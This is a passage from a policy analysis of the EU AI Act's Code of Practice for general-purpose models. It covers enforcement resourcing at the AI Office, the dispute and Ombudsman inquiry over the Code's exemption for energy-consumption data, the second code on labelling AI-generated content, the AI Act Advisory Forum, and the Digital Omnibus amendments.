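The checklist came out in late October 2026, nearly 15 months after the first companies signed. A general text was reasonable in a field that changes every few months, and guidance can be added later. But a provider that divided up these responsibilities in good faith in 2025 may now find that the Commission expected a different division.

How well the Code works will also depend on the AI Office, which had about 140 employees in April 2025, according to Eunews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. That same month, a draft of the procedural rules for investigations became public. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Office normally has five years to impose a fine. Under the draft, six kinds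 of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. This would give a small office more time to finish slow cases, but it would also reduce the pressure to speed them up.

### The dispute over energy data

The most specific charge against the Code is that part of it contradicts the law. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. A provider that does not know the figure may rely on information about the computing resources it used. The Code adds an exception for missing data. For example, a developer that trains its model in another company's data centre may not receive the figures it needs.

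Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the negotiations, called this a major loophole. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 29 July that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to correct it in its assessment. The Commission published the assessment three days later and accepted the Code. By the end of October, Lagodinsky had complained to the European Ombudsman. He argued that the exemption violated the binding text and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

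The Commission had told the complainant that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, which Digital Policy Alert lists as case 3162/2025/MIK. She asked the Commission to answer the point about energy and to explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code. She requested a first meeting by 20 March.

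The Commission's position rests on a sensible idea. Independent experts wrote the Code, and companies decided whether to sign based on their text. If officials could change it afterwards, the Code would no longer be the experts' own work, and a company might be bound by terms it had not agreed to.

But the Commission took the all-or-nothing approach too far. Although it could not amend the Code, it could examine its parts, and its opinion of 1 August 2025 did examine some, including the missing performance indicators and the documentation form. The Commission could have recorded in the same opinion that the Act's rule on energy prevails over the form. Its officials had been advising the chairs on the law for months, so they could also have raised the problem with them before July. When the only options are to accept or reject the whole Code, a mistake in a single field of a form can survive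 because nobody wants to reject the Code over it.

Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code for the whole EU through an implementing act. The Ombudswoman asked how the Commission would decide on that. Lawmakers abolished this approval power in July 2026, which made the question irrelevant.

The European Ombudswoman closed the inquiry in October. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) is mildly worded, even in its title, and an Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to do anything. The next obvious opportunity to correct the form is the review of the Code, due at least every two years.

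The Commission has meanwhile funded a study on measuring AI's energy use and consulted stakeholders on it. Digital Watch reports that the study covers development, training and everyday use, and that it may lead to an energy and emissions label. An agreed method could make the exemption less important, because a developer could produce a reasonable estimate without figures from the data centre's owner.

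### What the Commission kept and what it changed

The Commission evidently thought the first Code's process had worked, because it used almost the same design for a second code of practice, which covers the AI Act's requirements that companies mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes. Work on the second code began in September 2025, two months after the first Code came out. The process included a public consultation, an open call for participants, a plenary with working groups, and independent experts who chaired the work and wrote successive drafts.

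The second Code had two working groups instead of four. One dealt with companies that build generative AI and must mark its output in a machine-readable form. The other dealt with organisations that use such systems and must label the results for people. This division follows the law more closely than that of the first Code, in which one group dealt with both transparency and copyright. The plenary first met on 5 November 2025, and the chairs published a first draft six weeks later, on 17 December. The first draft of the earlier Code had taken about as long.

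The first signatures again came at the last minute. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *欧盟扩大人工智能法适用，8月2日起执行，180余家机构首批签约* (2026) that the Commission published the names of more than 180 signatories on 31 July 2026, two days before the duties applied. That is over eight times as many as have signed the Code for general-purpose models, but the labelling duties cover a far larger group of organisations, so the figure does not show that the second process was better.

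The AI Act Advisory Forum, which first met on 19 June 2026, differs from the Code plenary in how it is run. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members adopted their own rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, one for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. The AI Office chose the plenary's chairs, and no rule required a balance between commercial and non-commercial views.

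The Act requires the Forum to have a balanced membership and two elected co-chairs. Lawmakers wrote those rules before drafting of the Code began, so it would be wrong to credit the Commission with learning from complaints about the Code. The lawmakers wrote no similar rules for codes of practice. The Forum also has less to decide, since it gives advice and does not draft anything. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented the subjects it wanted advice on, and members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups.

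The template for fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27 is a better sign of learning. According to Uuk, the Commission published a complete draft with an explanatory note in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Organisations that will have to use the template can volunteer to test it first. For the training-data template in 2025, outsiders had seen only a preliminary outline.

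The Commission consulted less carefully when it reopened the Act itself. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 after a four-week call for evidence, and BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) objected that the Commission had skipped the impact assessment its own principles require. The environmental law group ClientEarth complained, not only about AI, that "reality checks" with selected stakeholders had increasingly replaced normal consultations and favoured big lobbies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) found many matches between the proposals and the companies' lobbying positions. Such a comparison can't isolate the companies' influence, because others, including the 40 European chief executives, had also asked for a delay. The negotiations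 broke down once in spring 2026, mainly over machinery and medical devices, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported. The amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, which had no finished standards, added prohibitions and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out, although the chief executives had asked for a pause in both sets of rules.
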